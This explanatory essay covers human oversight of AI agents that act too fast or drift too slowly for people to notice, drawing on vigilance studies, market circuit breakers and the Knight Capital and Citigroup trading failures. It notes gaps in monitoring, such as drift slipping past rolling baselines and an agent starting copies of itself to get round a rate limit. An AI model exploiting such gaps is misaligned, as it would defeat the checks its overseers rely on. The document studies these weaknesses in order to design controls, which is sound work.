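# Overseeing AI behavior that is too fast or too slow for people to follow

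## How very fast and very slow events escape human attention

Human supervision of an AI system means that somebody can see what the system is doing, judge whether it is acceptable, and change or stop it if it is not. The European Union's AI Act and many companies rely on such supervision. It works best for events that take between a second and an afternoon, which people notice. People cannot see what a computer does in a thousandth of a second, and they are poor at seeing a change that takes a year. The difficulty is greatest with agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending orders. An agent can act many times before anyone looks, and it can stay in service for months.

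Suppose a company has an agent tidy its customer database, and the agent misreads its instructions and starts overwriting good records at 20 changes a second. The engineer on duty needs five minutes to notice, decide what to do and stop it, which would count as a quick response in most offices. By then the agent has made 6,000 changes.

In the other case, an AI system that sorts insurance claims gets 1 percent of them wrong at first, and its error rate then rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. Each month a team compares the latest rate with the previous month's and investigates any rise of half a point or more. After two years the error rate has more than tripled to 3.4 percent, yet the system has passed all 24 reviews. This kind of gradual change in a system's behavior or accuracy, with no single moment of failure, is called drift. Under the same half-point rule, the team would have opened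 an investigation in the fifth month if it had used the first month's rate as its baseline, the record of earlier behavior with which it compares new behavior.

### Three delays

The overseer's response breaks into three parts. Detecting takes up the time from the start of the problem to the first alarm about it, which engineers call the detection delay. Deciding runs from the alarm to a choice of what to do, and includes working out whether this is a false alarm, one that goes off when nothing relevant has changed. Stopping lasts until the system has really ceased, along with any work it has already queued. Damage goes on through all three, so for an agent that does harm at a steady rate:

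harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose the engineer's five minutes consist of three minutes to notice the problem, a minute and a half to decide what to do and half a minute to stop the agent. A perfect kill switch, a control that immediately stops a system and cancels its pending actions, would remove only the last half-minute and save 600 of the 6,000 records. A monitor, a program or AI model that reads another system's activity and flags what looks wrong, might cut detection to one second. That would save far more records, but the agent would still make 2,420 changes because the engineer would still need two minutes to decide and act.

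Harm from drift adds up differently, because the rate of harm keeps rising. If the insurance system handles 10,000 claims a month, it makes 10 extra errors in the first month of drift, 20 in the second, and so on, for a total of 150 after five months and 3,000 after 24. This kind of harm grows roughly with the square of the delay, so a team that takes twice as long to notice faces about four times the damage. The time spent deciding what to do and stopping the system barely matters here, because two weeks of meetings is short compared with two years of unnoticed drift.

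### What people can notice, and for how long

Even the fastest human responses are slow compared with an agent's actions. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Each person did 120 trials after 20 for practice. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting equipment lag. The researchers estimated that seeing the target took 131 milliseconds and moving the finger took the rest. At 20 changes a second, the agent in the database makes four more changes before an average volunteer has pressed the button. The volunteers also had an easy task, because they knew what would appear, knew it would come within a couple of seconds, and had only one possible response.

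They also had to concentrate for only about four minutes. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. For two hours, volunteers watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps over a plain white background and reported its occasional double jumps. Mackworth's results, published in 1948, showed accuracy falling by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the work of tank crews. Across many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

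After a ten percent decline, somebody who began by catching nine signals in ten would still catch about eight. The decline also isn't universal. The same chapter describes experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 sources at once and their performance hardly fell over several hours, though they missed signals throughout. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or news of how the volunteer was doing. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect, which should worry anyone who staffs a control room. The National Academies chapter reports that people detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when the harmless events around those signals come faster. People monitoring an AI agent's activity log may have the same difficulty, because the log is a fast stream of mostly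 harmless events.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines when someone keeps watch for a long time. The watcher may become less able to tell a signal from the background (a loss of sensitivity) or less willing to report a doubtful one (a stricter criterion). Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963, when two pairs of researchers published opposite answers. They also take seriously a simpler possibility, that the watcher has stopped looking.

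The evidence for a stricter criterion is much firmer when the thing to find is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 breast scans, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of a hospital practice. They spread the scans over nine months, so that only about 1 percent of all the scans the practice read showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 scans in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, so rarity may not account for the whole gap. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists did worse when they believed that real patients depended on them.

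*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target but had no reliable effect on their ability to see one. Professionals showed the effect as much as novices did. The true effect may be somewhat smaller than the pooled figure, because smaller studies gave more extreme results, a common sign that weak findings went unpublished. The results also complicate the use of feedback as a remedy. Feedback helped Mackworth's volunteers stay alert, but in these searches feedback after every case was associated with a larger shift toward answering "nothing there", presumably because nearly all of it confirms that there was no target.

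Bad actions may make up far less than 1 percent of an agent's log. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game in which players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A person who checks an agent's actions one by one faces the same difficulty, even before approval fatigue, the tendency of people who must approve many actions to stop examining them.

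Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed that people can miss a large change to a picture they are watching if it happens gradually, even when no flicker or interruption hides it. Frey and Whitney (2026) later proposed a mechanism in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*. They showed each of 198 people a cartoon living room in which the couch slowly changed color for up to 40 seconds. The viewers knew they would be asked about the couch, but not that its color could change. Only 43 of them (21.7 percent) noticed the change. When asked for the couch's present color, people tended to pick an earlier one, and the error grew as the change went on. Those who watched for the full 40 seconds chose, on average, a color close to the one shown 27 seconds earlier.

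Frey and Whitney propose that the visual system blends what it sees now with what it saw a moment ago. The appearance used for comparison changes along with the object, so the couch never looks different from how it looked a moment before. To test this, they turned the couch into a boat at the last moment but kept the color the same. The bias toward past appearances shrank, as expected if the bias is tied to the object rather than to colors in general.

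The insurance team made the same mistake on paper by moving its standard of comparison forward each month. This is only a parallel, because a 40-second experiment cannot show how an organization behaves over two years, and an organization, unlike the eye, can write down January's figure and keep it. Missing drift in a quantity that somebody already measures is therefore partly a fault of procedure, though drift is harder to detect in something that nobody thought to measure.

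### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation gives people the job of watching machines, which they do badly. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, and much of what is left is watching for the automation to fail. But vigilance studies had shown that nobody can watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm has to do the watching instead, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. She added that making operators keep a written log does not help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

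When a plant installs a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot check in real time whether it is applying its rules correctly, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Taking over is no easier, because the operator must first catch up on the state of the process, which causes most of the critical delay. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a process by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation, and may have lost the manual skill through disuse.

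Bainbridge also recognized that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a slow failure by compensating for it. For example, if a heating valve is slowly clogging, the controller can open it a little wider each day, and the displayed temperature will stay on target until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to raise an alarm about unusual movement in what they control. For failures that unfold within seconds, she argued that the plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

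Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's experiments and on plant practice, and one step of its argument does not carry over neatly to AI agents. She assumed a computer whose decisions engineers could fully specify. Nobody can write out the rules by which an agent chooses its next action, so a person has less to check it against than Bainbridge's operator had. But when no rule settles whether a result is acceptable, judging it is a substantial task that a person may still do well given enough time, which fast events don't allow.

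### Control and oversight

Much of the confusion about supervision comes from using one word for both control and oversight, which Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Control takes place before or during an action, at the operational level, and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterward or at the level of management and policy, and is usually meant to find failures, correct them, or give people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight can help prevent harm, but only by triggering a control. For example, software that detects an anomaly and alerts an engineer does not prevent harm unless the engineer can intervene. The boundary between the two depends partly on how the system is defined. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a manager could describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end as either a machine under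 oversight or a single system with a built-in control.

Manheim and Homewood use the term "speed mismatch" for cases where harm occurs before the controller, human or mechanical, can react. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance and build them into the device. This works because they know what a fuel injector may and may not do. It stops working when the range of possible actions is open-ended or the surroundings change, and both are usually true of an agent with access to a company's tools.

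Oversight after the fact can be enough when someone finds the failure soon and can undo it. Banks catch some fraud only after a payment has gone through, and then reverse the payment. The 6,000 overwritten records are only a nuisance if they can be restored from last night's backup. If the agent had sent 6,000 orders to a stock exchange instead, a perfect log of them would not undo the trades. In the insurance case, the company could still pay the people it wrongly turned down if it can identify them, but that gets harder with every month the error goes undetected.

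People who build, regulate and study these systems have proposed five main ways to deal with the mismatch between the pace of AI behavior and human attention. The first is to slow the machine down, with waiting periods and required approvals, until a person can follow it. The second is to set limits in advance and let machines enforce them, such as with a circuit breaker, a rule that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The third is to have AI monitors watch agents at machine speed and stop them without waiting for a person. The fourth is to keep every trajectory, the full ordered record of one agent's reasoning, actions and results on a task, so that people can examine it and test the system later. The fifth and most pessimistic view is that people cannot oversee some of this behavior by any of these means, and that the systems which produce it should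 not be allowed to act alone.

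## Slowing machines to a pace people can follow

Slowing machines down is attractive mainly because people can pause a machine without knowing what is wrong with it. A limit set in advance guards against failures that somebody foresaw, and a monitor can flag only the trouble it detects. A pause also helps with unforeseen failures, because it stops the harm from growing while people work out what is happening. A speed limit helps even before anyone notices a problem. If the agent in the customer database could make only one change a second, it would overwrite 300 records instead of 6,000 during the engineer's five minutes.

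Most of the evidence on whether pauses work comes from stock and futures exchanges, which have used them for decades.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what is now called the flash crash. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders had been nervous all day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to $2.65 billion, less than half the morning's level.

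At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the stocks it owned. The program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale.

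The 9 percent rule limited how fast the program sold, but the program's own sales could raise that limit. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Every resale counted as volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell about 900 in the next. If reselling raised the volume to 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, even though no new buyers had arrived who wanted to keep them.

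Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders began selling the contracts they had accumulated, and the E-mini fell by about 3 percent. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all those traded in that time, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in those few seconds. Offers to buy had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1 percent of what they had been that morning.

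At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. The regulators' staff thought the pause had given traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. Five seconds is about 20 times as long as a simple human reaction but too short for anyone to diagnose a market, so much of the benefit probably came from letting computers place new orders. We also cannot tell from one episode whether the price would have turned without the pause.

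Individual stocks kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had their own automatic pauses, which went off when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to decide whether to keep trading, and many firms offered worse prices or withdrew. With no serious buyers left, some sell orders were matched with placeholder bids of a penny that nobody had expected to use. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 values. The exchanges later canceled those trades.

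CME's pause for everyone at once seems to have helped, but many firms also paused separately, which took away buyers the market needed. *Crash Cart*, by CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010), describes how arbitragers, who trade on price differences between markets, moved to other venues after the shock in futures and spread the disruption within minutes. Prosecutors later accused a London trader of contributing to the crash with fake orders, but how much he contributed is still disputed.

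### Today's halts and price bands

The US already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but they required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell less than that in the crash. The current rules measure the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent halts trading in all US stocks for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains that the two lower thresholds do not apply from 3:25 p.m. until the 4 p.m. close.

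A separate rule sets price bands for single stocks. The bands replaced an earlier set of single-stock circuit breakers in 2013, according to a New York Stock Exchange fact sheet. Nobody may trade a stock outside a band around its average price over the preceding five minutes. The band is 5 percent either way for most large companies and 10 percent for most other stocks priced above $3, with wider bands for cheaper stocks and for some stocks near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. On May 6, some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a penny after trading at around $40. A 5 percent band would have ruled out any trade below about $38 until the average moved.

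Because the average moves, the bands have the same weakness as the insurance team's monthly reviews. A stock that loses half a percent every minute stays only a little over 1 percent below its recent average, so it never touches a 5 percent band but loses about a quarter of its value in an hour. The market-wide rule would catch a slide like that across the whole index, because it measures from a fixed point, the previous close. But that point resets every trading day, so the rule does not detect a decline spread over months.

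As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the 7 percent threshold halted trading on four days. On three of them, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. *Circuit Breakers & Volatility Controls*, Backpack Learn's online guide for traders, is therefore too generous in treating that month as proof that the halts work. The halts may have kept trading orderly, which is their purpose, but it is hard to know without a comparable day without a halt.

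The same problem affects CME's account of its trading pauses in December 2018. One night that month, the exchange interrupted falling stock futures with several ten-second pauses, during which it accepted orders with a specified price and rejected orders to trade at any price. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) quotes CME's explanation that the pauses let more participants enter the market and so prevented larger moves. This fits what happened in 2010, but CME was judging its own safeguard.

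### Rushing for the exit

A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it begins. If enough traders do this, they push the price toward the threshold that triggers the halt, which economists call the magnet effect. People blamed this effect when China tried a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016.

The Chinese rule stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5 percent, and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. The market hit both thresholds on January 4, the rule's first day. After trading resumed from the first halt, the index reached the second threshold in seven minutes. In a Bloomberg report reproduced in Treacy's *China's Seven-Minute Selling Frenzy Shows Circuit-Breaker Risks* (2016), a Hong Kong sales trader said investors had rushed to sell because they feared a further fall. On January 7 the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12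 minutes after the opening, and the market closed for the day at around 10, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016). It had traded for about a quarter of an hour. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) calls it the shortest trading day in the 25-year history of the Chinese market. Regulators suspended the rule the same day.

Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news, and contributed to volatility and speculation. The CFA Institute article also cites a 2004 study of the Egyptian market by Tooma and Sourial, who found that circuit breakers made investors more risk-averse. But other economists using intraday data from the same days in China found no magnet effect, so the popular explanation is not settled.

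The Chinese rule was poorly designed. Its thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so traders returning from the first halt knew that a small further fall would prevent anyone from selling until the next day. The first two American thresholds are six points apart, and the 7 percent halt of March 2020 never led to the next one. Chinese shares also fell roughly another 12 percent between the rule's suspension and the end of January, so the circuit breaker can hardly have been the main cause of the decline. The episode is decent evidence against putting a final shutdown just beyond a warning halt, but much weaker evidence against halts in general.

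Halts can also push trouble into neighboring markets. If one exchange stops, people who urgently need to sell will try another, and dealers who rely on the halted market to judge what things are worth lose that information. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products for August 24, 2015. Many of these products were funds that hold a basket of stocks, and a dealer cannot easily price a fund while some of its stocks are not trading. The usual response is to coordinate halts and price limits across markets. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a law firm's guide, explains that stock options typically stop trading when the whole stock market does, and that certain stock-index futures have downward limits at the same 7, 13 and 20 percent. This coordination deals with a market-wide halt, but it cannot help much when hundreds of single stocks pause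 at different moments.

### Removing the reward for speed

Circuit breakers interrupt fast trading after something has gone wrong. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, wanted to remove much of the reason to be so fast. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer offers shares in an S&P 500 fund, and the E-mini price jumps, leaving the dealer's offer ten cents too cheap. The dealer tries to withdraw it while rival firms try to buy, and the first message to reach the exchange wins. If ten equally fast firms are in the race, the dealer loses nine times out of ten. A tiny speed advantage is therefore worth a lot of money. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a privately funded $300 million cable from 2010 that cut the round trip between Chicago and the New York area by about three thousandths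 of a second.

Budish and colleagues propose that an exchange collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. The dealer would usually have time to withdraw the outdated offer. If the dealer didn't, the rivals would have to outbid one another for it, because arriving first would no longer count. Speed would still matter if the news came so late in the interval that only the faster firm could react in time. If the interval were 100 milliseconds and one firm were 100 microseconds faster than another, this would happen in one case out of a thousand.

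In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that these "frequent batch auctions" would probably also make small flash crashes less likely. Dealers who do not fear losing every race can offer to trade more, and a market with more standing offers can better absorb a large order. According to Romero, defenders of high-frequency trading reply that it already makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in. The argument about crashes is a prediction, and batching would not have stopped a program from selling 75,000 contracts regardless of price. Nor would it let people follow the trading, since a tenth of a second is less than half the average reaction time.

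### Pausing an agent

During CME's five-second pause, traders and their computers could send new orders without being told to. But when a company pauses an AI agent, nothing improves until somebody examines what the agent has done.

The market record is more helpful on how to set a rate limit, a cap on how many actions an agent may take in a given time. The fund's selling program shows why the cap should not depend on something the agent can influence. Suppose a company lets an agent send one email for every ten that arrive. If the agent's emails are confusing and provoke complaints, the complaints allow it to send more. A fixed number per hour avoids this. The cap should also cover everything the agent can reach, for the same reason that American halts cover options and futures along with stocks. Otherwise, an agent limited to one change a second could finish sooner by starting ten copies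 of itself, each within its own limit.

Speed limits can cause long delays, though. At 20 changes a second, the database agent could work through 100,000 records in about 83 minutes, but at one change a second it would need nearly 28 hours. A company that pays for a fast agent will be tempted to raise the limit after a few weeks without problems. It can keep most of the protection with less delay by slowing only the actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending money, and letting the agent read and draft at full speed.

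A session pause stops the agent after a set number of actions or minutes so that a person can check its work. This takes less effort than approving every action, which soon leads to approval fatigue. It works better if the agent's changes wait in a queue until the pause, much as orders in a batch auction wait for the end of an interval, so that the reviewer sees their combined effect before any of them becomes final. An agent that makes one change a second makes 3,600 in an hour, far too many to read one by one, but a summary could easily show that half of the customer records no longer had phone numbers.

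Slowing an agent does little about drift. If the insurance system had handled half as many claims, it would have made half as many extra errors, but its error rate would still have passed the monthly reviews.

Pausing is sometimes more dangerous than continuing. If a car's driving software froze for as long as CME's pause, a car going 70 miles an hour would travel more than 150 meters with nobody in control. Braking to a halt in a traffic lane might also cause a crash, so the software has to keep driving until it finds a safe place to stop. In cyber defense, a pause stops only the defender. If an agent that is cutting infected computers off from a network pauses for 15 minutes, the attacker gains those 15 minutes. A market halt avoids this problem because it stops buyers and sellers together.

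These cases don't rule out pauses, but somebody has to decide beforehand what the system should do during one. The defending agent might keep its existing blocks in place and take no new steps that a person couldn't reverse. A database agent should finish or undo the record it is working on, since a half-written record may be worse than a wrong one. Events too fast even for a planned pause need the kind of automatic response Bainbridge wanted.

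### Waiting periods between models

Delay can also limit how fast AI systems improve their successors. Companies already use AI models to help develop the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. Each improvement may speed up the work on the next, until people no longer understand the changes or have time to check them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing improvement so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

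In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) notes that this is far shorter than Amodei recommended and attributes the gap to commercial pressure. Amodei said Anthropic might extend the wait over time.

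The proposed wait may slow progress less than expected. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated its effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the latest AI that has cleared its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

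Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This agrees with the other estimate but adds little confidence, because both come from the project's forecasting work. Lifland stressed the wide uncertainty and made the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many steps, each too small to count.

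A delay that barely slows progress can still be useful if people use the time well, for example to study a model. Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which by Lifland's estimate delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei said that the company used the time to move staff to security work, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is Anthropic's own and doesn't show how serious the issues were. A shorter wait of 14 days might allow a round of tests, but it would reveal almost nothing about behavior that changes over months.

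A company that waits alone may lose ground to others that don't, as with a halt on a single exchange. A law would bind its American competitors but not those in China. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. If the talks failed and China kept racing, Lifland would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

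Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks even a much slower pace would be reckless. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a sensible driver would stop rather than slow down a little. If there were six model generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous model, waiting 14 days at each would add up to only 12 weeks. The comparison is weaker if people use the wait for testing, because tests can help them see dangers ahead. But the tests would have to reveal the danger in time, and nobody has shown that two weeks of testing, or even 90 days, would be enough.

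## Setting limits in advance that machines enforce

Limits let people decide what to allow before something goes wrong, rather than during a pause afterward. For example, a company can decide that no agent may spend more than $500 a day. Its software can then detect a payment that would break the limit and refuse it within milliseconds, even while everyone is asleep, because people have already made the decision.

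Under this approach, people set the limits and check that they hold instead of trying to follow each action. Critics doubt that anyone can set limits for an agent as reliably as engineers do for a fuel injector. The most detailed evidence again comes from stock markets, because brokers must by law run such checks and regulators have published long accounts of two expensive failures.

### How an order passes through the checks

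In the United States, an order reaches an exchange through a broker, which must first check it under the SEC's market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). The European Union has a more detailed technical standard for algorithmic trading, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Britain kept this standard after leaving the EU, and its text appears in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

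Suppose a trading program tries to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each when the cheapest shares on offer cost $49.90. The broker's software might check the order in four steps, with limits that the broker has chosen:

1. **Price.** A price collar blocks any order too far from the current market price. With a collar of 5 percent, the program may bid up to about $52.40, so this order passes. A bid of $500 caused by a misplaced decimal point would not.
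2. **Size.** The order is worth $500,000. It passes if the broker allows single orders of up to $1 million and 20,000 shares.
3. **Repetition.** The software looks for duplicate orders and for too many messages in a short time. The European standard also requires a throttle that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
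4. **Total exposure.** The customer has a limit of $10 million, has already bought $9.2 million of shares and has $600,000 of orders outstanding. The new order would bring the total to $10.3 million, so the software rejects it.

The last check catches a series of orders that each look reasonable on their own. It works only if the software counts orders as soon as they are sent, as the European standard requires. Otherwise a fast program could send a thousand orders before the first one was recorded as a purchase.

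A European firm may send a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. Its risk staff must verify the request, and a designated person must authorize it. The American rule keeps the financial limits under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen them.

Once orders are in the market, European firms must monitor them in real time, and their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. The switch cannot reverse completed trades. The EU's rules for exchanges, reproduced by Better Regulation, add a second kill switch that lets an exchange cancel a member's orders in certain circumstances.

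The five-second deadline applies only to the alert. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", which could mean almost anything.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened there on August 1, 2012. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

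In the preceding days, a technician had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market, but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them properly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

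Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. From 212 customer orders it produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

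The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. One of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that identified the error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight did have limits. One capped how far an order's price could stray from the market, at 9.5 percent, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, as all 212 did. Another set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares were piling up. If the position grew at a steady pace, it passed that limit within the first second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The tool that displayed the firm's positions raised no automatic alarms and did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

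The most important limit Knight lacked was a cap on the firm's total exposure that would automatically stop further orders. Knight also had no check comparing the orders entering its servers with those going out. Such a check would have shown 212 incoming orders turning into millions of outgoing ones.

Senior staff at Knight saw the position growing when the market opened, but stopping the trading took 45 minutes. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its technicians tried to find the fault while the servers kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

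The market access rule, which required firms to have limits, had been in force for months by then, but Knight had not connected its limits to its order system. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup's London desk had more working limits, which stopped most of a much larger mistake. On the morning of May 2, 2022, a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for value. This created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

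The trader checked the size in a third field, which normally multiplied the units by the index price. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used a default price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected figure and continued.

At 8:56 a pop-up window showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, all of which the trader overrode with one click. The rest were hard blocks, which nobody on the desk could override. These rejected any single order worth more than $2 billion or larger than 200 million shares, and they removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second window then showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

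The missing limit was a hard block on the total value of the basket. Each remaining order was small enough to pass on its own, but together they were worth more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. London had only a soft version, which displayed a warning that day that the total could not be found because market data was missing.

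Further checks in the trading system rejected or suspended most of the remaining orders. One of them should have suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far, but staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent in the turmoil of March 2020 and had never reviewed it. The system also had an instruction to spread the sale over the day, which slowed the damage. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader canceled the rest, and it lost $48 million.

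The trading system produced 284 alerts about large orders in six seconds. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the team covering for it did not pass them on. The covering team called other desks and read the news to find out why European markets were falling. The trader noticed something wrong at 9:07, about ten minutes after the selling began, and needed another three and a half minutes and several attempts to cancel the order. A separate monitoring team raised the matter by email at 9:31, then followed up four hours later because nobody had answered.

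The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA, another British regulator, fined it £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). Within two weeks Citigroup had lowered the single-order limit to $250 million, returned the price threshold to 5 percent and given London a $4 billion limit on baskets. The basket limit would have stopped the order of May 2, but it is almost 70 times the sale the trader meant to make. A $3 billion error could pass it, though the lower limit on single orders might catch part of that. A much tighter limit would interfere with legitimate large sales, so any firm that sets a limit has to accept some errors or some delays.

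Other brokers have made similar mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of examination findings from the body that supervises American brokers, describes firms that raised limits temporarily without making sure they were lowered again, exempted some order types, or relied on several separate controls without considering their combined effect. A limit can appear to work in a firm's documents for years after someone has made it useless, so firms have to test it by sending it something it should block.

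### Limits for agents

A company can apply the same checks to an agent. It can cap the value of each payment and the daily total across all copies of the agent. It can also follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it by mistake, however fast it works. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cybersecurity agency, and its foreign partners advised organizations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and strictly control what the agents can access.

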